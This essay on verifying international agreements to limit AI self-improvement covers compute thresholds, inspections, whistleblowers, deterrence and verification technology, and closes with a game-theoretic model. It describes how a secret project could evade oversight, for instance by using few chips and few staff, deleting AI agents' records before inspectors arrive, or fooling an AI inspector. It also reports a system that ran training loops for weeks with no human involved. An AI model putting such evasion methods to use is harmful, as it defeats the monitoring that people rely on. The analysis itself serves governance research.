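A limit on computation alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year as algorithms improve. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would therefore take, after *n* years,

10^24 / 3^*n*

operations. After a little over four years that is 10^22, which 16 chips can do in a week without telling anyone. If automated research doubled the pace, so that the requirement fell ninefold a year, it would take about two years.

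Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The technical body could lower the limits immediately, subject to the council's approval after 30 days. As the limits fell, though, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

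They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that this ban might have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research. It could hold back considerable useful work, because the methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train can do the same for a useful one. But without the research ban, the limits on computation would gain only a few years.

### What leaves a trace

A large training run is hard to hide. It needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts without cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of these chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

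A search for a better algorithm can be much smaller. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could with the resources it had. It trained a small model from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, but an ordinary user had produced it with two general requests. If agents found a valuable method in experiments like these, their operator could carry it to a large data centre as a short file.

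The tools in the draft therefore differ in what they could reveal about self-improvement.

| Tool | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Whether large numbers of chips are missing from declared sites | What the declared chips are doing |
| Power and network measurements | Whether a site is probably training a model or running one | Whether the running model is doing AI research |
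| Inspection of training code | Whether a run uses an unapproved technique | Runs below 10^22 operations |
| Interviews and resident auditors | What researchers work on and how much they leave to agents | Projects that nobody interviewed knows about |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Projects with very few people |

Chip records already have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the manufacturers' sales records would not show that those chips are there. Domestic police could look for them, but other countries would want to know that the police had really tried.

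Inspecting training code is the most promising check on secret research, because using an algorithm leaves a trace. An unfamiliar technique in a medium-sized run would be good evidence that forbidden research had taken place. This check works only while useful models still need more than 10^22 operations to train.

Governments could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, up to 20 times a year in each country. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. It could not move a data centre in that time, but it could easily delete the records of what some AI agents were doing. The council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. But a refusal would arouse suspicion, and Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep spying on each other.

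Interviews can reveal things that meters don't record, such as whether people or agents choose the experiments. The number of people to interview is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and asylum for themselves and their families.

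Automation weakens both tools, because a secret project would need fewer people. Suppose each person on such a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one comes forward is

1 − 0.98^200 = 98%.

With ten people and a large number of agents, it is 18%.

### When the researchers are AI systems

Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they were not very worried about this difficulty, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to such work. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development.

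That change undermines an important part of the draft. A country could respect every limit on training while thousands of copies of an existing model searched for better algorithms. The draft's proposal to slow the connections between chips, so that they could run models but not train large ones, would do little to stop agents from writing code and proposing experiments. The power used by these research agents might also look much like that used by agents serving customers.

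The agents would still have to test their ideas, and inspectors at a declared site could look for an unusual number of small training runs. To learn more, the inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, which could expose trade secrets and private conversations. Scher and colleagues wanted an agreement before AI could substantially automate its own development, because afterwards the rules would have to cover running models as well as training them, with "more invasive measures". By their reasoning, an agreement for 2027 would need stronger inspection powers than the one they wrote.

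### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on states deterring one another. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres if necessary. Each country would expect this and hold back, without having to sign an agreement or admit foreign inspectors.

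The MIRI draft also allows sabotage and military force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as sanctions. A government that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI publication, considers how likely a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is and how to make one more stable.

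Deterrence still depends on detection, because a government can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, and an algorithm running on a few dozen computers is a less obvious target than a data centre. Mistakes would also be more dangerous under deterrence alone, because a false alarm could lead to an attack. Under a treaty, a wrongly suspected country could invite inspectors to confirm that it had done nothing wrong.

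### Building the means to check

Scientific American reported that in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if developers were able to slow down or briefly stop work on the most advanced AI. Anthropic promised research on systems that would let developers "verify that others globally have actually stopped or slowed", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. It expected to slow down or pause if such systems existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex arms control process and expresses doubt that the race can slow.

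Anthropic's condition is more demanding than the voluntary pacing plans because it requires proof about competitors. METR spent eleven weeks inside a company that had chosen to let it in, but verification between rivals has to work even when the other side is trying to cheat.

Fist and colleagues describe four kinds of technology that could help:

- Meters in a data centre could record power use and similar signals to infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
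- Secure parts of the chips could confirm facts about the code they run.
- A verifier could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results with what the operator declared, much as a tax office audits some returns.
- An AI inspector could read secret records, report only whether they break the agreement, and then erase its memory.

The inspector is the most useful of the four for the question about self-improvement, since it could read what research agents had been doing. But the other side could prepare material to fool it, and Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between the two. None of the four is mature. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification.

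Fist and colleagues want the US government and industry to set up a joint consortium to build prototypes and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams receive small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would reveal weaknesses sooner than laboratory tests, although Fist and colleagues concede that it could not match the skill of a national intelligence service.

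Mock agreements written by Fist and colleagues show that whether a rule can be checked depends heavily on its wording. One allows a cluster to run models but not to pre-train them, which might be possible to check with meters. Another allows reinforcement learning only if it aims to make a model better aligned, which they say "may be impossible to verify in principle". Many rules about self-improvement have the same problem, because they also depend on what the work is for. Fist and colleagues warn that if only crude rules can be checked, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a complete pause.

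In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues looked for methods that could show that a training loop is not improving itself past a given threshold. They found none, and "essentially no technical literature" on the problem. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers they surveyed dealt with the theory, limits or safety of self-improvement. Such methods are already needed. The survey describes one system that spent several weeks changing the data and recipe for a model's later training, launching the runs and deciding what to keep, with no human involved. It came eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. An inspector could count the chips such a system used, but has no established way to measure how much the loop had improved itself.

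### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer asks when two companies or countries would choose to start recursive self-improvement. In his model, a party that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other party gains nothing. The process also causes expected damage *r*, which both parties suffer equally. Two processes do twice the damage if their risks add up, but the second adds none if the risk is fully shared, as when self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. The table gives the results for one party, A, in an example of each case.

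| Who starts | Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | Risk fully shared, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* = −1/2 | 1 − *r* = −1/2 |
| Only A | 1 − *r* = 1/4 | 1 − *r* = −1/2 |
| Only B | −*r* = −3/4 | −*r* = −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first example is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each gain by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and end up worse off than if neither had. In the second example, A does best if neither starts, but if B is going to start anyway, A gains by starting too.

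Conitzer compares the second case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles and the house burns down, it makes no difference that the other didn't. He thinks people could end up in this position because they are used to everyone pushing ahead, and that they ought to be able to agree on the safer course.

Conitzer does not include verification in his game, but it is easy to add, and it does a different job in each case. In the second example, A only needs reassurance. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back costs A an expected *r*(1 − *q*), while starting costs *r* − 1. Holding back is better when

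*q* > 1/*r*,

which is two-thirds here. Inspections that made each side 70% sure of the other would be enough.

Reassurance makes the prisoner's dilemma worse, since a party that is certain the other will hold back still gains 1/4 by starting. Cheating has to have a consequence. Suppose B starts too whenever it catches A, and catches A with probability *d*. A's expected result from cheating is then 1 − *r* − *dr*, which is negative when

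*d* > (1 − *r*)/*r*.

With *r* at 3/4, a detection rate above one-third would deter A. B's threat to start is believable because starting is in B's interest once A has started. The calculation assumes that B finds out in time to respond, since the threat fails if A's process is already far ahead.

Verification can't help if the parties disagree about the danger. A government that puts *r* at 1/4 prefers both sides starting to neither starting, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. Conitzer thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. He attributes this range to people imagining very different outcomes.

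He also points out that starting is not really a single, sharp decision, though governments could make it one by defining a clear red line. The chance of detection depends on where they draw that line. Inspectors might well have a better than one-in-three chance of finding a secret training run on 100,000 chips, but nobody has shown that they would have the same chance of finding agents running on a few dozen chips to look for a better algorithm.
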